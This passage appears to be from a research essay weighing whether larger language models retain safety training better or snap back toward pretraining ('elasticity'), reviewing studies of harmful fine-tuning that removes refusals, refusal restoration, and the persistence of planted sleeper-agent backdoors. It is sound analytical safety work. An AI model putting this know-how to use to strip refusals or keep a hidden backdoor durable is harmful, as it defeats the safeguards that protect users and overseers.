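Ji and colleagues first tested whether base models resist moving away from their pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, saving three copies of each model during training. They then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones (forward) and later copies to imitate earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny. For Llama 2 7B on safety data, one pair of losses was 0.2730 backward and 0.2809 forward.

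This experiment shows no trend with size. The gap in training loss between forward and backward training was larger in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B in only four of nine comparisons. But this gap is an indirect measure of how quickly safety training disappears.

In their other experiments, which measured behavior, they fine-tuned base models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favorable and unfavorable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. That is surprising, because a better starting score alone would explain a larger drop but not a worse final score.

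To test the effect of size, Ji and colleagues repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B. In both versions, the larger models' scores fell faster than the smaller models' scores at first and more slowly later. They interpret the fast phase as a return toward pretraining and the slow phase as resistance to leaving it. They also tested a 72B model, only to confirm that elasticity exists at that size, and it showed the same general behavior.

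Other explanations fit these curves too. Any score falls more slowly as it approaches its minimum, and a model whose score falls faster gets there sooner. Elasticity predicts that the decline should slow near the base model's score, even if that score is well above the minimum. For example, if the base model wrote favorable reviews half the time, the decline should slow at around 50%. Faster learning alone gives no reason to expect a slowdown at that point.

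In another experiment, the researchers reversed the order and trained the models on unfavorable reviews first. The larger models again changed back more readily. This fits elasticity if the base model's behavior lies between favorable and unfavorable, so that both reversals begin by moving toward it. But we would also expect this result if larger models learn more from each example, whatever its content.

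The experiment on pretraining volume comes closer to testing the theory because it keeps model size constant. Ji and colleagues used copies of TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, saved after between 0.1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. With film reviews, the scores of copies with more pretraining fell faster at first and more slowly later across this whole range. With safe and unsafe answers, the researchers report the same pattern between 2 trillion and 3 trillion tokens.

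Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining reduced forgetting in image classifiers, whereas Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining made OLMo-1B more fragile. The OLMo-1B result contradicts a different part of the elasticity theory, which predicts that what a model learns from a larger pretraining dataset should be harder to change. More pretraining might therefore make both the model's old abilities and its newer safety training easier to damage. If so, fragility would describe the effect better than a pull back toward pretraining.

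### Knowledge is not refusal

Most studies of forgetting measure knowledge and skills, which can stay the same while a model's behavior changes. In CapTrack, a Qwen3 model with 80B parameters scored 0.4% higher on a general knowledge test after legal training but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages. Llama 2 70B kept its general knowledge when Lermen and colleagues removed its refusals, so a model that forgets little can evidently still lose its safety training.

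CapTrack is an exception because it also measures how often models refuse unsafe requests. After preference training on legal data, refusals fell by 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models, with no clear dependence on size. The training data wasn't harmful, so these results show how unrelated training affects refusals, not how well refusals withstand a direct attack.

That distinction may explain much of the disagreement between the two theories. A network can learn to distinguish frogs from ships and still classify airplanes and cats correctly if it represents the two tasks separately, because their correct answers don't conflict. Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to comply with the same kind of request it learned to refuse. Separate representations offer little protection there, because the model can't both refuse a request and comply with it.

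The length of the earlier training also seems to have different effects in the two cases. Ramasesh and colleagues continued training on task A for about ten times as many steps as accuracy needed to level off, and this didn't increase forgetting when the network learned task B. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, where the new training reversed the old, models' scores fell faster if they had received more of the earlier training.

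### Where the predictions differ

Neither theory makes precise predictions about refusals, but if we extend both to safety training, they differ in several ways:

| | Larger models retain more | Larger models are more elastic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Refusals last longer | Refusals disappear sooner |
| Safety restoration | Easier if the old refusals survive underneath | Harder than removal, and increasingly so with size |
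| Planted behaviors | Last longer | Fade sooner |
| More pretraining at the same size | Refusals last longer | Refusals disappear sooner |

The overall trend Bowen and colleagues found for harmful fine-tuning supports elasticity more than better retention. But they found a similar trend for political slant, and a slanted answer isn't obviously closer to pretraining than a balanced one. Faster learning in larger models explains both results without any special tendency to return to pretraining.

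The evidence that larger models retain more of their safety training is somewhat stronger when the harmful training covers a different subject from the one being tested. In Domingues and colleagues' Qwen3 and Gemma 3 pairs, narrow harmful training increased dangerous answers on other subjects less in the larger model. But Schreiber and Goldstein's results for insecure code suggest the opposite, so the effects of narrow harmful training don't always spread less in larger models.

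Restoring refusals with a single repeated example took only a handful of updates, much like removing them, and it worked at every size of Llama 2 up to 70B. This fits poorly with elasticity. If safety training pushes a model away from its pretraining, restoring refusals should take much more effort than removing them. The results show no sign of a large imbalance, or of resistance that grows quickly with size.

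Elasticity is consistent with some fast recovery, because harmful fine-tuning may push a model past its base version's behavior, making the first part of restoration a return toward pretraining. In that case, the theory predicts that recovery should slow once the model is about as safe as its base version. In the single-example experiment, Llama 3.1 8B recovered until it answered none of the harmful requests, so any such slowdown must have been brief.

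Zhao and colleagues saw more selective forgetting in larger models during safe retraining. This fits better retention more closely than it fits a stronger tendency to return to pretraining. We might expect it if larger models represent biased and harmless examples more separately, so that correcting one disturbs the other less.

Experiments with planted behaviors don't clearly favor either theory. The original sleeper-agent results fit the theory that larger models forget less, but the results of the Llama replication don't. In the replication, training backdoors in for longer generally made them more durable, whereas Ji and colleagues found that training a behavior in more thoroughly made it disappear faster. The difference may again depend on whether the later training contradicts the earlier training.

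Comparing released models of different sizes can't distinguish between the theories, because a larger model may also have had more pretraining text. Researchers would need to vary model size and the amount of pretraining text independently, then count the harmful examples it takes to remove refusals. For models pretrained on the same text, better retention predicts that a larger model needs more examples, faster learning predicts that it needs fewer, and the elasticity theorem predicts no difference. For models of the same size, the theorem predicts that one with more pretraining needs fewer examples, while better retention predicts that it needs more.
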